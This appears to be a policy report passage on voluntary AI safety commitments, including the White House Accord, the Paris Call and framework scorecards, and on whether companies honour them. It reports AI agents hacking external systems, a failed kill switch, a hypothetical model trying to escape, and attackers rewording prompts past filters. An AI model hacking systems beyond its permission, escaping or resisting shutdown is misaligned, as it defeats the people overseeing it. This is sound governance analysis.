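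Seven months later, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed a domestic text. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models in tests and tell the public more about what the models can do. Much of this resembles the Seoul text, which suggests that developers on both sides of a geopolitical rivalry find these practices acceptable. The two texts are not independent evidence, though, because the Chinese drafters could read the Seoul commitments and Zhipu had already signed them.

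The Paris summit of February 2025 dealt with different worries, such as who would have access to AI and whether a few companies would control the market. China signed the summit's statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security. US Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech there that too much regulation could kill the industry. The two governments seem to have refused for different reasons, and a text that satisfied one might have made the other more reluctant.

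The Singapore Consensus avoids most of these problems by setting priorities only for research. It covers how to measure risks, build more trustworthy systems and keep control of a system after release. A researcher who thinks loss of control is unlikely can still support research into it, perhaps to show that it is unlikely. But the document doesn't restrict what companies release in the meantime.

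A year after refusing to sign in Paris, the United States signed the New Delhi declaration, alongside China and more than 80 other governments. Its measures are voluntary and mostly concern spreading AI's benefits. Some developers separately promised in New Delhi to publish summary data on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages. Unlike most of the other texts, these promises would help a regulator in Kenya find out whether Heron works badly in Swahili.

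### Which practices recur

In the table below, "yes" means the signatories promised the practice. "Own level" means they promised it but each company decides how strict to be. "Weak" means the text only encourages the practice, covers part of it, or allows wide exceptions.

| Text | External evaluation | Incident reporting | Disclosure | Capability thresholds | Stop rule | Common risk limit | Sanction |
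|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Yes | Weak | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Bletchley | Weak | No | Weak | No | No | No | No |
| Seoul | Weak | Weak | Yes | Own level | Own level | No | No |
| Chinese commitments | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Paris statement, 2025 | No | No | Weak | No | No | No | No |
| Singapore Consensus | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| New Delhi | No | No | Weak | No | No | No | No |
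| White House Accord | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Paris Call | Weak | Weak | Yes | No | Weak | No | No |

Disclosure appears most often, probably because developers write their own disclosures. Heron's makers could describe the model's abilities honestly and still leave out a test that embarrassed them. In Seoul, the companies reserved the right to withhold information that would increase the risk or reveal too many commercial secrets.

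Five of the texts support some form of outside evaluation, but none of them states how long the testers should have or how much of the model they should see. The Partnership on AI's guidance omits these details too.

It is more surprising that the texts have so little on incident reporting. A, B and C all accepted it easily, but that example assumed the burden was the same for everybody. In reality, a company that reports an incident may face bad headlines and lawsuits, while most of the benefit goes to competitors and the public. If a developer gains 10 points from reporting but loses 12, it will resist even though everyone else is in favour.

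Companies face a real risk of being sued. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* mentions a class action against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, and a warning in Anthropic's investor prospectus that the company may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". This risk gives companies a reason to keep reporting duties out of the texts, though it doesn't prove that they did so for that reason. The EU code has firm reporting deadlines, but there the duty to report comes from a law.

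Capability thresholds appear only in the Seoul text, where each company sets its own. Suppose a test measures how many novices can complete a difficult step in making a pathogen, and 10% succeed without AI while 45% succeed with Heron's help. A developer that had set its threshold at 30% would have to add safeguards or hold Heron back, while one with a threshold of 60% could launch the same model, and both would have kept the promise they made in Seoul.

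Even strict limits can add up to a large risk if each company sets its own. If n companies each accept a yearly probability p of causing a disaster, and the disasters are independent, the probability of at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten companies each accept a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 9.6%. To keep the total at 1%, each company could accept only about 0.1%. These numbers are invented, and real failures may not be independent, since several companies could share the same flawed safeguard. Even so, somebody would have to choose the total and divide it among the companies, and a new developer would also need a share.

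Disagreement about risk does the most damage when people try to set a common limit. Sunstein's method of moving from broad principles to specifics works for a practice, such as letting outsiders test Heron, but much less well for a numerical limit. People who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and 25% would have to agree on how to estimate a particular model's risk, and then on how much risk is acceptable.

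The cost of delaying a launch may also explain the empty columns, and we can't tell from the texts alone whether cost or disagreement matters more. The Seoul signatories accepted a stop rule once they could set the threshold themselves, which fits both explanations.

The list of risks has changed too. The White House text of 2023 and the Bletchley Declaration both cover bias alongside biological weapons. The Accord and the Paris Call cover more fully how companies should organise their safety work, but do not mention discrimination. C has gained the most from this change, since loss of control was absent from some of the earlier texts and is a main subject of the Paris Call. A would have little reason to sign either of the two newest texts, except that outside testers might find unfair decisions while looking for something else.

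### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord's title is misleading because the text applies to existing frontier models. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. On the day of the signing, he ordered federal agencies to use the term.

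The Accord is two pages long and consists mainly of four "layers of controls and audits". Reuters, citing a White House statement, reported that members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December to set dates.

| Layer | What each company should do | Date agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
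| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes the problems | Aim to meet and review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

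Suppose Heron, while in training, tries to connect to a server outside the company. The monitoring should catch the attempt. The internal team should find out why Heron could reach the network and have the fault repaired. Later, the external auditor should test whether the repair worked, and the board committee should read the team's and the auditor's reports. This would be an improvement for a company that had left everything to its engineers. But nobody outside the company and its auditor has to be told about the attempt, and the company may keep training Heron in the meantime.

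The first layer covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This clause deals with something that had already happened, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed tests in which their models went further than intended. It is also the closest the Accord comes to addressing C's fear of losing control. The word "unintended" means a company could still let a model attack a system on purpose, for example in an authorised security test.

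The auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If Heron's developer designs a filter to block 90% of requests for working attack code, and the auditor confirms that it blocks 90%, the control passes. One request in ten still gets through, and the Accord does not specify whether that is too many.

Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the text does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single way of testing. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Until those standards exist, two auditors could examine equally dangerous models, use different tests and reach opposite conclusions.

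The December dates make the promises easier to check, because a company either has or has not hired an auditor by December 31. But the auditor is due up to a month before the minimum standards, so at first it may have little to audit against. It could use that month to help improve the standards, although it would then be judging rules it had helped to write. The companies say only that they "will aim" to meet the deadline for the board review. Reuters gives no date by which an auditor must finish its first assessment and mentions no duty to publish it.

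The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" mentioned in some coverage of the September meeting is probably another name for the Accord. Duball uses the name for the four-point plan itself. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as a voluntary document from the White House and leading AI companies that could lead to a standard for self-regulation. Both descriptions fit the Accord. Londono welcomes it as a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

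### Signing for different reasons

The Accord's signatories expected different things to follow from it. Trump opposes new AI legislation and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". For him, the Accord shows that a law is unnecessary. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) similarly sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and self-police.

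Zuckerberg described the Accord to reporters as "a start", and wrote that it should give people more confidence in the technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saw no conflict between innovation and safety. Amodei said that AI carried "very real risks" and that ways of dealing with them were still under discussion. He had already called for slower development, and he later suggested mandatory audits.

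One sentence in the Accord allows for all of these positions. It says that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Amodei can regard the four layers as a draft for legislation, and Trump can sign the same sentence because "may" does not commit him to anything. The 2023 White House text was firmer, since its signatories expected their promises to last until a law replaced them.

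This is an incompletely theorized agreement of the kind Sunstein described, and it has the weakness Stix and Maas warned about. The signatories agree on hiring auditors but have not settled what should happen if an auditor finds a serious problem and the company ignores it. Trump might leave the matter to the company's board, while Amodei might want a regulator to step in. If Congress took up a bill based on the Accord, the six companies and the president could cite the same two-page text to support or oppose it.

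Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, objects to the whole approach. He thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the harm. Someone with this view could still welcome an external auditor, since evidence from audits would be useful in court. But if the Accord makes a law less likely, as Trump seems to hope, its supporters and critics are arguing more about its political effect than about the four layers.

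The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" shows the same problem with agreements about speed, because its signatories gave conflicting reasons for signing. Their signatures are evidence that they support the letter's request, but poor evidence of the conditions under which each would agree to end a slowdown. For example, one signatory might want time for engineers to learn to control AI, while another wants time for workers to retrain. A breakthrough in control might satisfy the first without reducing the second's concern about workers.

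### The Paris Call

President Macron convened the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part, many by video, including Altman and Amodei. The drafters presented the text as continuing earlier efforts, among them the Seoul commitments, the UN Security Council meeting of 23 September and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models".

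Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces the text, which contains three main commitments. Under the first, policymakers, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework should focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models that act against their developers' intentions or escape control. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository.

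A standard format would help readers compare developers' results. If Heron's developer reports that novices made "moderate" progress with the model's help and a competitor reports a score of 45%, nobody can tell which model is more dangerous. But the signatories decide which findings are sensitive, so they could withhold the most alarming results, which are often the ones that could help an attacker.

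The second commitment concerns responsibility. The signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, under their oversight. The obligations this creates vary by country. A developer in the EU already has to obey the AI Act, while a developer in a country without such standards has nothing to comply with yet. Policymakers also recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

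Under the third commitment, the signatories will share information and build early warning systems. Governments also promise confidential channels for employees and other whistleblowers with reasonable grounds to worry about a systemic risk. The Accord has nothing comparable, and its reports go to a committee of the company's own board.

The verbs show how far the signatories were willing to go on each practice.

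| Verb | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Commit | Disclosing a model's abilities, limits and known risks; supporting outside evaluation "where appropriate"; building ways to shut a model down; protecting whistleblowers |
| Acknowledge | The danger that people will remove a model's safeguards |
| Recognise | The importance of monitoring and internal governance; the value of better incident reporting; the need for clear legal responsibility |
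| Explore | Whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help, and what it should cover |

The shutdown promise is the most useful new one. It applies to every model within the developer's control, including models still in training and those used only by its own staff. This fills a gap in the Partnership on AI's guidance, and OpenAI's failed kill switch in September had shown that the danger is real. However, the signatories did not say when a developer must use the switch. Heron's makers could install an excellent one, let Heron break into a hospital's network without using it, and still argue that they had kept their promise.

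The phrase "within their control" also let open-weight developers sign, because it excludes copies that other people have downloaded. In a separate sentence about those copies, developers acknowledge the risk of abliteration (editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests) but want to preserve the benefits of open models. A company that publishes weights and one that considers this reckless can both accept that sentence, which does not settle whether to publish Heron.

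The wording on incidents is weaker than that of the first and second commitments. The signatories describe rapid alerts as essential but agree only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. They give examples of what to share, such as serious cyber incidents, failures to control an AI and early signs of serious harm. But they set no deadline and have not yet agreed on how to classify incidents. Until they do, one company may report as a loss of control what another considers a routine software fault.

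### Who signed in Paris and who did not

The official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). It also lists four civil society organisations: Yoshua Bengio's LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French research institute Ifri.

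The Dutch government's list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but leaves out Sakana AI and all four civil society groups. The Canadian page invites new endorsements, which probably explains the three extra governments, but doesn't explain why Sakana AI is missing. Together, the two lists include nine governments, ten companies and four civil society groups.

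Even the wording varies slightly between versions. The Dutch version and the host's own copy, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), list "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version omits it. Verification can mean checking whether others have kept their word, which governments often find harder to accept than a promise to be transparent. The omission may also be a mistake, or Canada may have posted an earlier draft.

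*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, so the US government knew what the others were considering when it stayed out. Google and Meta had accepted external auditors in the White House Accord six weeks earlier, so a general objection to outside checks is unlikely to explain their absence. They may have disliked the promise of oversight by national authorities, or not wanted to sign a text their own government had declined, but this is guesswork.

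CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation that helped launch the 2025 call for international red lines, complained that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement. Stanciuc likewise notes that the signatories agreed on no shared limits for risk. The text itself contains no numbers, deadlines or penalties. A defender could point to the promise to obey national standards, since a national authority may be able to impose fines. But those fines would come from national law, which would bind the company whether or not it had signed.

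A stricter text might have had fewer signatories. Hugging Face hosts open models, Anthropic keeps its weights private, and LawZero's founder has warned for years about losing control of AI. They could all support shutdown switches and a common format for test results, but they probably would not agree as quickly on a level of ability above which nobody may publish weights.

Another text, the Dumfries House Principles, followed on 4 December, the day after the Accord's signatories agreed on their dates. With so many texts, companies can choose which to sign. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all four texts that Western developers have been asked to sign: the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments, the Accord and the Paris Call. Google and Meta signed the first three. Microsoft and Cohere signed the Paris Call but not the Accord.

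Because of these choices, companies that sell similar products have made different promises. Google has promised the White House that it will hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, but it has not joined the Paris promise to build shutdown switches for models in training. Microsoft has joined the Paris promise but has no deadline for hiring an auditor. If both were about to release a model as capable as Heron, a hospital choosing between them would have to read several documents to learn what either had agreed to do.

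## Are the agreed practices carried out?

These documents describe what each company has promised to do, but not whether it does it. Several groups of researchers have tried to find out. Most large developers have published the documents they agreed to publish, but it is much harder to tell what they do afterwards, and nobody has good data on whether this has made people safer.

### Publishing, following and reducing harm

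Suppose Heron's developer promises to stop people using the model to write attack code. We could check whether the developer has published a policy on this, whether it follows the policy, and whether fewer attacks succeed.

Publishing is the easy part. METR found promises of safeguards against misuse in all 12 of the company policies it compared. Heron's developer also follows its policy if its filter blocks 90% of requests for attack code, as designed. But an attacker can reword a refused request and try again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

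1 − 0.9ᵏ

An attacker's chance of getting past the filter is about 65% after ten attempts and 90% after 22. The filter may still deter casual misusers, and the developer could close the accounts of people who keep trying. If the developer doesn't close them, the filter will hardly hinder a patient attacker, even though the developer has published its policy and always followed it.

A company can also do better than its documents suggest. If Heron's developer had excellent safeguards and wrote nothing about them, a researcher who relied on public documents would give it a low score.

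### Who has published a safety framework

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. Four more companies had joined the original 16 by then. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from about that time, shows that 11 of the 20 had published a framework, counting a draft from xAI. Of the other nine, seven had published nothing, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

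The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks companies' promises, used a stricter test and concluded that most of the original 16 companies had broken at least part of the promise. Its examples included Meta, which had published a framework, and Mistral AI, which had not.

NVIDIA soon brought the total to 12, where it remained in December 2025. METR then still listed six companies without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, now Z.AI. Mistral and Z.AI still had none in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Z.AI has since helped to write a risk framework for open-weight models. This would fulfil its promise if we treat the text as Z.AI's own policy, but not if we treat it as advice to developers in general.

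### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, adapted the criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They assessed how each company planned to identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how it planned to divide responsibility for them. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

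Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are much stricter than the Seoul text, so these scores don't mean that the companies broke their promises. Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as aspirational and acknowledge that risk management for AI is young.

They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best of the 12 companies' passages on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. So other companies have already promised much of what the typical framework lacks. However, a promise is easier to make if a company doesn't expect to have to keep it. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five leading developers, whose models are the most likely to trigger the hardest promises.

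Ten of the 12 frameworks earned at least half marks for setting out how the company decides whether to develop or release a model. But the median score for measures against loss of control, C's main fear in the earlier example, was only 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. None of the frameworks included a promise to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

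The rankings depend heavily on the method. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, a rating that covers a wider range of conduct, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

Stelling and colleagues assessed only documents, but they mention one clear case of a company not doing what its document said. xAI promised in its framework to share its evaluation results, then released its model Grok 4 without a model card. Its February 2025 draft had also set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded those for cyberattacks, and in August xAI published a final version without them. The timing looks bad but doesn't prove why xAI removed them. Google DeepMind's wording also became vaguer. One of its thresholds had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress as an example, but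 the next version referred only to "historical rates".

### What companies can show they have done

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the 16 signatories of the 2023 White House commitments had kept them. The team divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

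The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple signed a year after the first companies and had less time.

Some of the points were easy to earn. All 16 companies got a point for reporting what their models can do, which a company needs to do anyway to sell them. The average score for watermarking or otherwise labeling AI-made content was 92%, but only eight of the companies made models that produce sound or images. The other eight received full points because they had no such content to label. A company with 11 out of 30 points (37%), including four for watermarking, would have 7 out of 26 (27%) without that category.

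Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives their average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because the data company Palantir gets no points in the text but full marks in the table. Either figure may be too low, since companies have good reasons not to describe their defences. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to earn two of the three points, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

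The study also shows that a company can earn a point for a promise while doing something that works against it. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two organisations that fight child abuse, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They doubted whether promises as vague as "protecting children" mean much.

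We can't learn whether any of this reduces harm without knowing how often harm occurs, and Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) suggests that we usually don't know. The Partnership reviewed more than 150 documents from 13 organisations to see how they share information about use, effects on society, incidents and user feedback. It rated the leading organisations' progress on each practice as moderate or significant, but rated the rest of the field's progress on incidents as limited. It rated the rest of the field's progress on sharing information about use as limited in one summary table and moderate in the other.

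The public now has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs. Companies also report child sexual abuse material that people upload or generate. But the Partnership found that nobody outside the companies knows how common other kinds of misuse are. This review is the closest the Partnership has come to the yearly check it planned in 2023, but it covers four practices for sharing information rather than all 22 guidelines. Some of the largest developers are members of the Partnership, so it may be rating organisations it depends on.

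### Grading the whole company

The Future of Life Institute tries to cover documents, conduct and harm together. For its Summer 2026 index, it gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators and sent the companies a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged their grades.

Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.AI and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. (The institute's text lists OpenAI's grade as a C+, but OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just under the 2.3 needed for that grade.) No company scored above a D+ for preparing for AI that people might be unable to control.

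One of the six areas covers harm that has already happened. Reviewers gave xAI a failing grade in this area, partly because of reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of real people, including children. The area also includes tests of how safely the models behave, which the institute regards as a minimum because they miss harms that are hard to measure or trace to a product, such as wrongful deaths and self-harm. So even the results in this area can't show whether a company's safety practices prevented any harm.

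The experts decided for themselves how to weight the indicators within each area, which let them use their judgement but makes the grades hard to reproduce. Some indicators measure something other than safety. For example, one is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, but a company with excellent safeguards could still oppose the ban.

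| Study | What it covers | Results | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's list | 20 signatories of the Seoul commitments | 11 frameworks around the deadline, 12 in December 2025 | Publishing |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 frameworks, 65 criteria | 8% to 34%, median 18% | How much the documents promise |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies, 30 indicators | 13% to 83%, average 53% | Conduct that companies disclose |
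| Partnership on AI | 13 organisations, 4 practices | Leaders moderate to significant; others often behind | Disclosure of use and effects |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies, 37 indicators | F to C+ | A mixture of promises, conduct and known harms |

OpenAI scored 83% in one of these studies for showing that it had acted on its promises, which were fairly modest, and 33% in another for how much its framework promised.

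### When Anthropic changed its promise

None of these studies deals well with a company that changes its promise before the promise becomes hard to keep. Anthropic had pledged not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, it dropped the part that would have required it to pause even if it had no significant lead over its competitors.

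That condition makes Anthropic's main reason clear. If Anthropic paused while a competitor close behind kept going, it would lose its position and somebody would still build the dangerous model. The older rule that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones rested on a milder form of this argument, that Anthropic would then add little to the overall risk.

This argument is much stronger for some dangers than for others. Suppose five companies have models that could help somebody make a biological weapon, and none has adequate safeguards. If Heron's developer pauses, an attacker can use one of the other four models, so the pause achieves almost nothing. But a pause would prevent Heron from escaping during a test, whatever the other companies did. If each of the five companies had an independent 2% chance of a model escape in a year, the chance of at least one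 escape would be 9.6%. With one company paused, it would be 7.8%.

Defenders of the change could reply that if a careful company stops and a careless one takes the lead, the careless one may set the standards that customers and governments get used to. Whether that outweighs the smaller chance of an accident depends on how much more careful the first company is, which outsiders find hard to judge.

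The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were unconvinced, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Because each company's exception depends on what the others do, one company lowering its standard can give the rest an excuse to lower theirs.

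By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had supported a joint pause in principle. But the institute notes that they wanted several leading companies in different countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify. None of the companies offered to stop first, and none specified what would trigger the pause or who would decide when it ended.

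Anthropic handled the change more openly than some of its competitors. Stelling and colleagues note that it published extensive reasons, while xAI and Google DeepMind weakened parts of their frameworks without clear justification. METR's *Published company policies* also lists the earlier versions of Anthropic's policy, so anyone can compare them. The policy went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 within months.

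The reviewers still gave Anthropic's framework the best grade, a B-, because it remained the most detailed. If we check only whether a company follows its current policy, a company with a weaker policy can do well more easily. A fair check would also compare the current policy with the one the company had when it asked for people's trust.

### When agents went beyond their tests

The incidents of 2026 are a better test of what companies' practices could do, because companies can't revise their promises in the middle of an accident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed tests in which their models had gone further than intended. OpenAI's incidents included an intrusion into an Australian government site in June, an attack on Hugging Face in July and a kill switch failure in September. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute mention an agent at Alibaba Cloud that acted without permission,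 but they thought the company had handled the incident properly.

OpenAI already had many of the agreed practices. It had a safety framework, tested its own models and let outsiders test them. In the index, which closed to new evidence on 3 June, it ranked first for assessing risk. In July, containment failed while the company was carrying out one of the agreed practices. The ranking was not necessarily wrong, because the reviewers were judging how many dangers OpenAI tested for and how it used outside testers, not whether the tests could hurt anyone else.

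The frameworks weren't much help with this kind of failure. Stelling and colleagues found that companies wrote more precisely about security than about preventing misuse. But these security measures are mainly meant to stop a model's weights from leaving the company, and an agent can attack someone else's website without its weights going anywhere. Rules on controlling the agent itself belong to the area where the median score was 6%.

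In the index, the institute had also recommended that OpenAI check the risks of internal use before that use began. OpenAI had told the institute that it completed outside testing only "after some period of broad internal use". We don't know whether an earlier check would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it would have covered a period in which a model can already do harm.

A practice that seems sound can also fail because nobody has tested it under realistic conditions. That may be why OpenAI's kill switch failed. Stelling and colleagues gave NVIDIA the highest score for emergency procedures because it had promised regular safety drills. A drill on the same system under similar conditions might have exposed the fault in OpenAI's switch.

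The attack on Hugging Face became public in the month it happened, while the Australian breach took about three months to become public. OpenAI may have told Australian officials sooner.

Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI a perfect score for information sharing, based on what it had disclosed by the end of 2024. OpenAI earned the points partly by joining the Frontier Model Forum and signing an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute. These channels can carry warnings to competitors and American officials, but neither was set up to warn a health agency in Canberra. A better indicator would be how long a warning takes to reach the people whose systems a model has entered.

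The companies then made new promises, including the White House Accord's clause on hacking and the Paris Call's clause on shutdown, and OpenAI arranged for some kind of embedded evaluators. These are sensible responses to what went wrong, but they will also need checking.

Anthropic also changed its schedule. In February it had dropped its promise to pause alone, but it says it later delayed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks without waiting for its competitors. The delay is a small part of what the old pledge could have required. Still, it suggests that we can't infer from a promise that a company will act, or from the lack of one that it won't.

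The US government imposed some of the interruptions, including the summer's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models. Under one of these, a Commerce Department order suspended Fable 5 within days of its public release. These delays are not evidence that voluntary commitments work, because the government required them.

### Would they have done it anyway?

A company that keeps a promise may have wanted to do the same thing anyway. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, so the summit can't have caused it. Companies also help to write these agreements, and they have a reason to suggest things they already do.

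Wang and colleagues found that the companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. The two extra months probably don't explain the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the first group's existing business better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum also scored higher, at 74% compared with 41% for the other companies, but they include some of the world's largest companies, which can afford more staff to write and publish reports.

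Companies' statements about their motives are only slightly better evidence. At the time of the Paris summit, OpenAI wrote that it was updating its framework in keeping with the commitment it made in Seoul. That may be true, but describing an update this way earns a company credit for keeping its word even if it had planned the update anyway.

The best evidence that an agreement changed something is when companies published their frameworks. MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025) cites the International AI Safety Report's finding that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12. If the total was 12, no more than five companies had one when the year began. METR (2025) already counted 12 in March. So about seven companies published their first framework within three months, close to the February deadline,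 and METR's total then stayed the same for the rest of the year. The two counts may use slightly different definitions, but so many companies probably would not have published at the same time without the Seoul agreement.

This shows an effect on publishing, and perhaps only on its timing. To measure an effect on conduct, researchers could compare how much signatories and other companies changed over the same period:

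effect = (S₁ − S₀) − (N₁ − N₀)

Here S₀ and S₁ are the shares of signatories that follow a practice before and after the agreement, and N₀ and N₁ are the same shares for companies that didn't sign. Suppose the share of signatories that give outsiders early access to their models rises from 20% to 60%, while the share among other companies rises from 15% to 45%. The share rose by 40 percentage points among signatories and by 30 among the others, so the agreement's estimated effect is 10 points.

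The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the agreement. This is doubtful for frontier AI, because there are few developers and they differ widely. Alibaba and DeepSeek, for example, didn't sign the Seoul commitments but signed similar Chinese ones in December 2024. New laws also make the comparison harder. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. After 2025, a better framework may therefore be a response to a law, even if the company credits a voluntary promise.

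The effects of future agreements would be easier to measure if each company, before signing, filed a statement of what it already does and what it plans to do in the next year. Suppose Heron's developer writes that it gives outside testers one week and has no plans to change this. If it then signs an agreement that requires four weeks and starts giving them four, we have a much better reason to credit the agreement. The evidence would be stronger still if several companies that used to allow different periods all moved to exactly four weeks. Most existing agreements contain no numbers, so researchers can't look for this pattern.

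Records of the companies' internal decisions would also help. An embedded evaluator might see a memo showing that managers wanted to launch Heron on Monday but waited until the tests were finished because the company had signed a protocol. One such memo would be better evidence that the protocol changed the company's behavior than a long list of completed practices, provided the evaluator was also free to report cases where the protocol made no difference.

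An auditor could also choose at random which of a company's promises to examine each year, and tell the company in advance. If companies kept the audited promises more often than the others, the auditing would probably be the reason. This would measure the effect of auditing a promise, but it wouldn't show what the company would have done if it had never made the promise.

Microsoft and Cohere did not sign the White House Accord, so comparing them with the six signatories is a small natural experiment. If the signatories hire auditors by the Accord's deadline at the end of December and the other two don't, the Accord will probably have affected at least the timing. To learn whether it affected anything more important, we would need to see what a company does when its auditor finds a serious problem just before a launch.

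## What makes a voluntary agreement bind

If an auditor finds a serious fault in Heron a week before launch, the developer will compare what it would lose by waiting with what it would lose by ignoring the auditor. Under the White House Accord, a developer that ignores the auditor loses little and faces mainly embarrassment. The chemical and nuclear power industries also tried to police themselves, with very different results.

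### A chemical code without penalties

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most Americans didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so careful firms suffered for the failures of careless ones. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, created a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

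The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but each company chose its own target. Either phasing out a toxic solvent or using less office paper would count. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and no outsider had to check the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the codes but had never done so.

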